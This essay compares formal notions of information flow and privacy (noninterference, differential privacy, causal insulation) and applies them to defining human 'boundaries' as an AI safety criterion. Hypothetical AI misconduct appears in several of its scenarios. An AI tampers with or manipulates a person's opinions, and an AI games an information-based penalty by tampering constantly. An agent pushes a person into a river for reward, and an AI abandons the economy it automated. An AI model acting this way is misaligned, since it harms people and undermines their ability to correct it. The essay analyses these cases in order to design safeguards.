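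McLean calls this system intuitively secure because the information flows from the public clerk to the secret one. Nondeducibility ignores the direction of flow, since P(i | o) is zero exactly when P(o | i) is. The definition avoids this problem only in systems where every user can enter anything at any time. The secret clerk's rejected attempts would then also count as inputs, and the public clerk could not rule any of them out.

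McLean's intuition is less compelling if there are only two numbers, because a public clerk who types 1 then knows that the secret number is 2. If that number is the code to a safe, the public clerk can open the safe even though the secret clerk has sent him nothing. Noninterference guarantees that even a treacherous secret clerk cannot signal to the public through the system, but the public may still be able to work out what the secret clerk typed.

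Encryption gives the opposite results. Let the system publish O = I XOR K, where K is a random secret key. Someone who sees O cannot rule out either value of I, so nondeducibility holds. Goguen and Meseguer's machine has no randomness, so the key has to be part of its initial state. Once the key is fixed, changing I always changes O, so noninterference fails. The original definition of noninterference detects unit-level influence, like that of the outer switch on the masked lamp. A later, probabilistic version only requires that the distribution of what the public sees stays the same when I changes, and the encrypted message meets that requirement.

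Nondeducibility also ignores how likely each secret is. Suppose a public terminal prints, with equal probability, either a secret four-digit PIN or a random four-digit number. Whatever it prints, every PIN remains possible, so nondeducibility holds. Yet the printed number is the PIN with probability slightly above 0.5, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a guess. McLean uses a similar example against another definition that ignores probabilities.

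Neither definition covers a secret that the system itself produces. Suppose a key generator turns a public seed into a secret key and displays the key on a public screen. Both definitions still hold, because there is no secret input to delete or deduce. McLean's remedy is to count the generating program as a secret input. Deleting the program then removes the key from the screen, so noninterference fails, as it should.

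The table uses the original definitions, without that remedy. In the second column, keys and coin tosses are part of the initial state, and noninterference fails if the secret affects the output for at least one initial state.

| System | Noninterference | Probabilistic noninterference | Nondeducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who must choose different numbers | holds | holds | fails |
| Encrypted message | fails | holds | holds |
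| Terminal that prints the PIN or a random number | fails | fails | holds |
| Generator that displays its key | holds | holds | holds |

### The log that comes first

McLean tried to repair the inferential approach by taking time into account. One version of his condition is

P(oₜ | iₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁) = P(oₜ | oₜ₋₁),

so that the previous secret state does not help to predict the next public one. If the boundary counts as part of the public side, this is the condition for Critch's exfiltration to be zero, and McLean published it 32 years earlier.

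McLean also found a case in which a statistical dependency is not a breach. Some systems keep a secret log of everything that public users write. They write each entry to the log before the public file, so that a user can't crash the system before the log is complete. If a user types a random bit, the log perfectly predicts the next state of the public file, but only because the user's typing determined both. McLean concludes that a breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

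Whether the log influences the file depends on how the system enforces the order of writes. If the program writes to the log and then to the file, altering the log has no effect on the file. If it checks the log before each write to the public file, anyone who tampers with the log can block the write. The two programs produce the same records as long as nobody tampers with the log.

McLean's final version conditions on the whole public history. If it includes what the user typed, the log gives no further information and the false alarm disappears. McLean leaves open whether this works for every harmless correlation. The condition also misses some real influence. A public file that repeatedly copies a secret setting meets the condition if the setting never changes, just as the copying computer had zero infiltration.

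### Experiments from outside

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved that the causal reading of noninterference is exact. They use the probabilistic version and translate the system into one of Pearl's structural causal models. The system has interference if and only if, for some b, i and i′,

P(o | do(b), do(i)) ≠ P(o | do(b), do(i′)),

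where b is a sequence of public inputs and i and i′ are sequences of secret ones. Like Galles and Pearl's causal irrelevance, this compares two settings of the secret.

The theorem matters to people who can't inspect the system they are studying. Researchers who want to know whether a website uses visitors' personal information to choose advertisements, for example, can't read the site's code or reset it to an earlier state. Tschantz and colleagues prove that nobody in this position can be certain of the answer. Suppose the researchers infer interference from some outputs. Another system could produce the same outputs whatever its inputs were, and by the same method they would wrongly infer interference there too. A similar argument shows that they can't establish noninterference with certainty either.

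But if interference is a causal effect, a randomised experiment can provide strong evidence of it. Suppose an experimenter creates 20 identical browser profiles, picks ten at random to visit websites about cars, and otherwise treats all 20 alike. Later, all ten receive car advertisements and none of the others do. If the visits had no effect, those ten profiles would have received the advertisements anyway, and the chance of randomly picking exactly those ten is 1 in 184,756.

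Tschantz and colleagues review a study by Guha and colleagues, which found that a profile of a gay man received many more advertisements for nursing schools. Someone reading the advertisements would probably not have noticed the connection, so a visitor who answered one could reveal his sexual orientation to the school without knowing it. Influence on the advertisements can therefore make inference possible.

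Such experiments have two limits. Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, and Tschantz and colleagues leave detecting noninterference to future work. An effect also does not show where the information went. Google might pass it to an advertiser, which then changes what it asks Google to display. The experiment tests Google and its advertisers together, and the combination can have interference even if Google alone does not.

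### Limiting the effect of one record

Noninterference would make a survey useless, because the published figures have to depend on the answers. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and two colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much they can depend on any single answer. Let A be a program that uses some randomness to turn n people's records, d₁ to dₙ, into a published output. It is ε-differentially private if, for every output o, all possible records and any replacement dᵢ′ for one of them,

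P(A(d₁, …, dᵢ, …, dₙ) = o) ≤ e^ε × P(A(d₁, …, dᵢ′, …, dₙ) = o).

The replacement can be a blank record, so the formula also covers a person's decision not to take part. If ε is zero, no record affects the output, which is noninterference. A larger ε permits more influence. The formula contains no probabilities for the records themselves, so it avoids Dalcy's problem of choosing a distribution over histories.

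*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) describes a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. To put numbers on the example, suppose that half of all families carry a certain gene and that Byron has it exactly when Ada does. Each enters a record, "yes" or "no", into an app, which reports that record with probability 0.75 and the opposite otherwise. The survey publishes the app's reports for both of them.

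Changing Ada's record changes the probability of her report by a factor of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 and has no effect on Byron's report. The probability of any published pair therefore changes by a factor of at most 3, so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The probability that both reports are "yes" is 0.75² = 0.5625 if the family has the gene and 0.25² = 0.0625 if it does not. An observer who began with even odds that the family has the gene would therefore raise them to 9 to 1 after seeing two "yes" reports. With ten relatives who all share the gene, the most likely result is eight reports of "yes" and two of "no", which raises the odds to 3⁶ = 729 to 1, even though the effect of each record is still limited to a factor of 3.

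The table gives the probability that Ada's and Byron's reports both say "yes".

| Treatment | If the value is "yes" | If the value is "no" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe Ada's record | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 9 |
| Set Ada's record | 0.375 | 0.125 | 3 |
| Set Ada's gene | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 9 |
| Set Byron's gene | 0.375 | 0.125 | 3 |

Observing Ada's record also reveals Byron's, because both depend on a gene that Byron inherits from her. If Ada enters a false record, Byron's record doesn't change. Changing Ada's gene would have changed both records, but changing Byron's gene would have changed only his.

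Differential privacy limits the effect of a person's record but not the effect of the trait it describes. Tschantz and colleagues connect this to McSherry's distinction between secrets *from* you, such as the record you hand over, and secrets *about* you, such as your genes.

The guarantee also depends on where the noise is added. It holds for Ada's "record" in the sense of what she enters into the app. If "record" meant the report that leaves her phone, the survey would give no protection, because it publishes that report unchanged.

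### Does differential privacy assume independent records?

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala disputed the popular claim that differential privacy makes no assumptions about the data. According to a history of the dispute by Tschantz and colleagues, Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that a definition of privacy should hide the evidence that a person took part, and they believed that a single record contains all of that evidence only if the records are independent. Liu and colleagues went further in 2016, writing that the guarantees of differential privacy are valid only for independent records, a claim McSherry called false. Other later papers claimed that differential privacy assumes an observer who already knows every record except one.

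Tschantz and colleagues point out that nobody disputes the mathematics. They rewrite the formula in several ways and compare each version with the original:

- **Observe one record.** The limit then applies to the first row of the table, where the ratio is 9. This version is strictly stronger than differential privacy, and the two are equivalent only under an extra assumption, such as independent records.
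- **Observe every record.** This version is equivalent to differential privacy if it has to hold for every possible population. For Ada's family alone it would have nothing to compare, because her record and Byron's never differ.
- **Set one record.** This version is also equivalent to differential privacy if it has to hold for every possible population, and it does not require independent records.

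The second version agrees with the third because the records are the only direct causes of the output, apart from the program's own randomness. The output therefore has the same probabilities whether we observe the values of all the records or set them.

The third version needs to cover every population because changing one record in the actual population can fail to reveal an effect, much as with the three wires in the majority vote. Suppose there are two records, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, and neither is 2 in the actual population. A program always outputs 0 if both records are 2, and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. This program is not differentially private, but a test that changes only one record in the actual population would find no effect, because it would never produce two 2s.

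Tschantz and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is a causal property and does not assume independence. If independence is assumed, differential privacy also limits what an observer can learn from the output about a person's record. Their analysis settles what the formula means, but not whether limiting a record's effect on the output is enough for privacy.

One of Kifer and Machanavajjhala's examples suggests that limiting the effect of a person's data isn't always enough, even on a causal view. Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, who then link their accounts. Deleting Bob's account and links leaves the link between Alice and Charlie in place, although it would not exist if he had never joined. The definition limits only the effect of Bob's data, not the wider effect of his joining. Tschantz and colleagues answer that a causal model could state this requirement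 precisely, though they accept that modelling a social process accurately is difficult.

Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful output can prevent every disclosure if observers may have any background knowledge. An inferential guarantee therefore has to assume limits on what observers already know or on how the records are related.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* shows that a proposed definition of privacy that allows for correlated records can also go wrong. That definition counts a program as private if a simulator could produce nearly the same output without the person's record. If Ada's record always matches Byron's, the simulator can fill in hers by copying his, so a program that publishes every record unchanged counts as private. Differential privacy rules out this program because changing Ada's record alone would change the output.

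### Taking part and being found out

Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith expressed the guarantee in terms of an observer's beliefs without assuming independence. They compare what the observer believes after a survey that used a person's real record with what he would have believed if it had used a blank or false one. Even if Ada had entered a blank record, so that her report was random and told the observer nothing, Byron's "yes" would still have raised the probability that she has the gene from 50 to 75 per cent, which changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1. If she enters her real record and her own report is also "yes", the probability is 90 per cent and the odds are 9 to 1. Her decision to enter her real record therefore changes the odds by a factor of 3, as before.

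Whether this counts as a failure of privacy depends on what one expects of privacy. McSherry doubts that people can claim privacy for facts about themselves that others can infer without their data. He calls such a right "forgettability" and objects that enforcing it would stop scientific progress and prevent people from using data. Some of the researchers he was answering treat such inferences as privacy violations. He challenged them to justify that view, and Tschantz and colleagues knew of no work that explicitly took up the challenge.

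Tschantz and colleagues illustrate both concerns with a neural network that Wang and Kosinski trained to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If Wang and Kosinski had used a differentially private training method, each participant would know that his own photograph had made little difference to the network. But anyone with the network and a photograph could still try to infer the orientation of the person in it, even if that person took no part in the study. Refusing to take part would hardly reduce that risk, and to avoid it, a person would have to persuade many others to refuse too. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider the causal definition relevant to one person's decision to take part, and the inferential definition relevant to what the participants decide together.

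## Which notion should a boundary violation track?

People working in computer security and data privacy worry mainly about what gets out, while AI safety researchers also worry about what gets in. Some of these researchers want a definition of a person's boundary that an AI system could follow, or that engineers could check before letting the system act.

### What the boundaries are for

Critch wants a rule that people and AI systems could agree on even if they want different things. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he guesses that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. Mutual information and causation mean much the same to everyone, so he expects wider agreement on preferences stated in those terms than on idiosyncratic ones. He labels this speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it. As an example of such a rule already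 in use, he cites the Belmont Report, which directs American scientists to respect the autonomy of their human subjects. In a later post, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

The researcher davidad, formerly a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a narrower use in mind. In his plan, engineers keep a superintelligent system in a box and take out only plans for limited tasks that verifiably meet certain safety criteria, one of which is that a plan must not violate the natural boundaries of humans. His ultimate goal, he says in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), is to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries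 won't be enough for safety, and that clean air and water, for instance, would probably need their own rules.

### Seven scenarios

Suppose Nora is deciding whether to support a new law, and will support it with probability 0.5 if nobody interferes. I is her opinion, except in the secret scenario, where it is a gene she carries, and the surgery scenario, where it is the state of her body. B is what her senses register at the time, and O is what an AI system does. The last column of the table gives the judgement most people would probably make.

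| Scenario | Screening off | Causal insulation | Unit-level influence | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora and the AI read the same news | fails | holds | no | no violation |
| The AI tampers with her brain | fails | fails | yes | violation |
| Another device cancels the tampering | holds | fails | yes | violation |
| Her implant has a back door that nobody has used | holds | fails | yes | a danger, but no violation yet |
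| The AI learns her secret from public records | fails | holds | no | disputed |
| The AI manipulates her by talking to her | holds, unless the speech is tailored | holds | no | violation |
| A surgeon operates with her consent | fails | fails | yes | no violation |

The shared news plays the same role as the broadcast to the two radios. With the same error rates, the AI's support for the law raises the probability that Nora supports it from 0.5 to 0.82, but changing the AI's opinion would not change hers. If B included everything she saw yesterday, it would screen off her opinion from the AI's, because the news reached her through her eyes.

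The secret also involves a shared cause, much as in the example of Ada and Byron. If Nora carries a gene exactly when her mother does, an AI that reads her mother's published record learns something about Nora. But Nora's gene doesn't affect her mother's record, and what the AI learns doesn't affect Nora's gene, so insulation holds in both directions.

In the tampering case, an implant makes Nora support the law whenever the AI switches it on. The implant fails all three criteria. So does the surgeon's knife, which also reaches the inside without going through her senses.

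The cancelled tampering has the same structure as the heater that cancels the weather. A protective device, which counts here as part of B, detects the implant's current and reverses its effect, so Nora's final opinion is unrelated to what the AI did. Causal insulation still fails, because the AI's influence would show if the device were held fixed. If the device is allowed to respond, the AI has no effect on her final opinion, but if the reversal takes an hour, her opinion is not her own during that hour.

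The back door is a remote control in a medical implant. Nobody has ever sent a command, so O never varies and screening off holds trivially. But sending one would change what happens in Nora's brain.

Ordinary speech reaches Nora only through her senses. Once we know what she heard, knowing the AI's reasons for saying it doesn't help us predict her opinion, and changing those reasons while she hears the same words would change nothing. When the AI tailors its speech to her, however, knowing its aims can help us predict her opinion even after we know what she heard. Suppose half of all people are contrarians, who support whatever the AI advises against, and the AI knows whether Nora is one. If it wants her support for a law, it advises her to oppose the law if she is a contrarian and to support it otherwise. If it wants her opposition, it does the reverse. An observer who hears only the advice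 cannot predict her opinion, but one who also knows what the AI wants can predict it with certainty. Her temperament plays the same role here as the key in the encrypted message example.

Screening off fails when manipulation is tailored to its target, but it also fails when a teacher picks the explanation that suits a particular pupil. Its failure is therefore a poor test for manipulation.

### Inward violations

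Causal insulation is the better criterion for inward violations. Under it, the shared newspaper is not a violation, but the cancelled tampering and the back door are. Screening off gives the wrong result in all three cases.

Safety is another reason to prefer the causal definition, because an AI may be trained or selected to score well on whatever criterion its designers choose. Suppose the AI switches on Nora's implant on half of all days, at random. Her opinion then carries 0.31 bits of information about the implant. If the AI switches it on every day, she always supports the law and the information falls to zero. A designer who penalised only the bits that cross the boundary would reward the AI for tampering with her every day. Constant tampering doesn't evade a causal test, because the tester decides when the implant is on.

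In the table, insulation and unit-level influence agree in every row. They disagree if the implant reverses Nora's opinion instead of fixing it, so that she opposes the law whenever she would have supported it. She still supports it half the time, as with the masked bit, so both screening off and insulation hold, yet each use of the implant changes her mind. Unit-level influence is what matters to Nora here, but detecting it requires knowing the mechanism or having a record of which way she was leaning beforehand. An engineer should use unit-level influence if they can inspect the implant, and settle for insulation if they can only run trials.

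Neither criterion distinguishes the back door from actual tampering, because both depend on whether *some* setting of O would make a difference. To decide whether a violation has happened, we have to compare what the AI did with some default, such as leaving the implant alone. If the AI never uses the back door, its behavior matches the default and no violation has happened, but the back door is still a reason not to install the implant. Republican political philosophers similarly distinguish interference from domination. A slave with a kind master may suffer no interference but is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time.

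Participants in the debate over Critch's measure disagree less than their formulas suggest. Critch counts bits, but he and Demski both want a boundary to provide causal separation, and Dalcy guessed that causal separation needs its own measure. Dalcy's objection to infiltration also matters for Critch's wish for a rule that different parties can check. Two parties who expect different histories can calculate different amounts of infiltration for the same boundary, but they can both observe the same experiment.

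### Outward violations

People want different things from a boundary's inward and outward directions, so the case for judging both by the same criterion is weak. The compilation divides an agent's boundary into exclusive abilities to control some things and to observe others, and likens these to write and read privileges on a computer. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket and treats exfiltration as a loss of privacy. So one could judge inward violations by influence, and outward violations at least partly by what somebody learns.

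The contrarian example gives a reason to care about what an AI learns, whatever its source. If the AI guesses Nora's temperament correctly with probability q, her opinion ends up as the AI wants with probability q. At q = 0.5 the AI has no control over her opinion, and at q = 1 it has complete control. This holds whether the AI scanned her brain, which a causal test would detect, or inferred her temperament from public records, which a causal test would miss. In their dialogue, Lakin goes further, saying that someone who could scan and simulate your brain would no longer have to treat you as sovereign.

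But an outward rule based only on what is learned would be far too strict. It would forbid the AI to read the newspaper, because the AI can then guess Nora's opinion with 82 per cent accuracy. It would also forbid a doctor to infer a disease from a patient's family history.

A workable version has two parts. The causal part forbids the AI from getting information from Nora by any route that bypasses her own actions, such as a brain scan. The informational part lists facts about her, perhaps her genes and psychological weaknesses, and limits how well the AI may know them from any source. Writing that list means deciding which facts are private, which people disagree about, as the dispute over differential privacy showed. The informational part therefore gives up some of the neutrality that attracted Critch to boundaries. It also needs an assumption about what the AI already knows, because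 limiting new information doesn't remove existing knowledge.

### Where the causal model comes from

A causal test needs a causal model and a list of permitted interventions, and the data provide neither. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI system might find people's boundaries by causal discovery. Its only evidence that this would work in the real world is a conversation in which a researcher on causal incentives seemed to think it possible.

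The list of interventions is less of a problem for AI than for grasshoppers or cholesterol. The outside that matters most is the AI itself, and its designers know which outputs it can produce, so those outputs are a natural list of ways to set O. Designers can often set them at will, and can read the software that determines them.

Holding B fixed is harder, because B is what a person sees and hears. One way is to show many people exactly the same messages and activate the AI's other devices for a random subset of them. Any systematic difference between the two groups must then have come by a route other than B. This trial would be unethical with an implant that might change people's minds, so for dangerous influences someone would have to inspect the mechanism instead.

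The informational criterion is no easier to apply. An AI may do things that no AI has done before, and in those cases the probabilities that infiltration requires could also only come from a causal model.

Even with a perfect model, someone has to decide how much influence is too much, because no one is ever exactly insulated. A commenter on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad asks whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath violates another's boundary, and asks the same about a little alcohol and a lot of it. The commenter also points out that property and town boundaries depend on culture and local law. Critch's hope for a neutral rule is more plausible for skin and skulls than for land.

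### Manipulation through the senses

A boundary that forces all influence through the senses still lets manipulation through. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objects that knowing an attacker can reach you only by the expected route doesn't help much. The commenter adds that a person who builds a detailed model of a hostile environment may bring the attack inside by thinking about it. The only reliable low-level defence the commenter sees is to take no input at all, possibly for a very long time.

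The objection is serious for Critch, because he wants to exclude this kind of influence. In the later post he writes that an AI should not interfere with a human's perceptions, actions or thoughts in ways that reduce the human's ability to decide whether to correct it. Infiltration, like screening off and causal insulation, takes the perceptions as given, so it does not limit what the AI may do to them.

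The total effect of O on I includes the effects of manipulation, but it also includes the effects of every honest argument and weather forecast. We therefore need a criterion for which influences count as boundary violations.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose an approach that works on the AI's incentives. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to damage it on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. They train the agent to maximise only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part. To score an action, they calculate the reward the action would bring if the delicate part took the value it would have had under a default action. This extends Pearl's natural direct effect to any chosen set of paths.

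In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push him into the river first. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. They instead make the person's position delicate and score each action as if he stayed where he was. The short way then counts as blocked even if the agent pushes him, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If he falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

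Designers could treat an AI that earns a reward each time somebody supports the law in the same way. If opinions are delicate, every message earns the same reward, so the AI has no reason to prefer a manipulative message, but also none to prefer an honest one. To allow honest persuasion, the designers would have to split the route through Nora's mind, for instance into one path through the evidence she considers and another through her fears. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to divide the world into such variables, and that deciding what is delicate is an ethical choice.

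Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that recommends articles to users, who by assumption become more interested in whatever they see. They treated the users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. The preferences still drifted, though less than under ordinary training and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed them. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but also raise the possibility that the most engaging articles happen to be the most radicalising, which would make this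 doubtful.

According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary". An agent trained on a path-specific objective does not try to influence the delicate part, but this is weaker than trying not to influence it. Such an agent would accidentally knock a person into a river if the person were in its way.

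No experiment can identify these path-specific effects, except within a single time step. Designers can calculate them in a simulation if they make further assumptions, so the method depends on having a good simulation of the person it is supposed to protect.

### Consent

The table gives the same results for consented surgery and for tampering with a brain. Lakin and davidad give the example of an overzealous AI that enforces such a rule by stopping a surgeon's knife from piercing the skin of a patient who has agreed to have a tumour cut out.

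Critch says a crossing is not a violation if it follows the system's own decision rule. He imagines two paramecia (single-celled organisms) called Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

This is a reasonable idea, but Critch's mathematics doesn't express it. His decision rules don't depend on the outside, so they can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero. When Alex's DNA enters, Bailey's next state depends on what that DNA contains, so infiltration is positive and every decision rule is partly wrong. The same number of bits would enter if Alex forced its way in.

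A causal test can tell the two cases apart by setting Bailey's decision to "stay closed" and checking whether the DNA still gets in. If Nora had said no, the surgeon would not have operated, but her refusal would not have stopped an AI from using the implant. On this test, a direct influence on the inside counts as consented to only if the system's own refusal would have prevented it. Although the test is counterfactual, hospitals can apply it fairly well because they know what their surgeons do when patients refuse.

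Consent requires that refusing would have prevented the act, but this condition is not sufficient. If the AI lies to Nora until she agrees to the implant, refusing would still have prevented the operation, so her agreement meets the condition. Critch's version has the same weakness, because the lies reach her through her senses and her decision rule processes them like any other input. He would have to count the operation as respecting the rule. Any account of consent therefore needs a separate account of manipulation. It also has to cover unconscious patients, who cannot refuse, and the compilation's author warns that consent does not always cancel a violation.

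davidad hopes that a more general idea of Critch's, "boundary protocols", will cover such cases. He thinks it would be strictly better than boundaries alone if it worked out, but in 2024 he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

### Harm as a different test

Boundary violations and harm can each occur without the other. If surgeons cure Nora by operating against her will, they violate her boundary but benefit her. Cancer harms her from within, without any violation. The compilation quotes an account of davidad's plan that accepts this consequence. According to that account, the plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because treating cancer would mean crossing the boundary.

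Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action as the amount by which the same person would have been better off under a default action, or zero if they would not have been better off. Benefit is the amount by which the person would have been worse off under the default, or zero if they would not have been worse off. Expected harm is the average harm over everything that could happen.

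Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, of whom half recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the averages are:

| Action | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
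| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The harm of Treatment 2 is the probability that a patient would have recovered untreated (0.5) and dies of the treatment (0.2). Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, so survival rates alone don't distinguish them. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

Harm is thus unit-level influence with a direction and a size, so it shares the difficulty of the masked bit. Suppose a perfect trial shows that 50 per cent of patients survive without treatment and 80 per cent survive with it. Those figures are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, and only knowledge of how the treatment works can narrow the range.

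An AI that ignores what would have happened anyway can make bad choices. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an assistant manages an investment for Alice that returns $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can add a guaranteed $10 to the return, multiply the investment by up to 20, or cancel it and give back her $80. An assistant that is averse to variance never chooses the guaranteed $10. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. Penalising an AI for sharing Nora's opinion after they read the same newspaper is the same mistake. An assistant that is averse to *causing* losses never reduces Alice's expected return.

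Richens and colleagues also prove that this problem affects any objective that scores only the action, its context and its outcome. If the user cares enough about outcomes, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the objective favours needless harm, even if the AI retrains afterwards. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

Like path-specific objectives, counterfactual harm depends on the choice of default. Richens and colleagues use a placebo as the default for a medicine, and standard practice as the default for a negligent doctor. The choice is harder in an example from a commenter on the compilation, in which an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone starves, but no influence has bypassed anyone's senses or skin, so this isn't a violation under any of the three criteria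 in the first table. The counterfactual harm is zero if the default is for the AI to do nothing, but enormous if the default is for it to carry on as before. Lakin replied that an AI which had promised to support people would be stealing from them if it stopped, which in effect makes the promised support the default.
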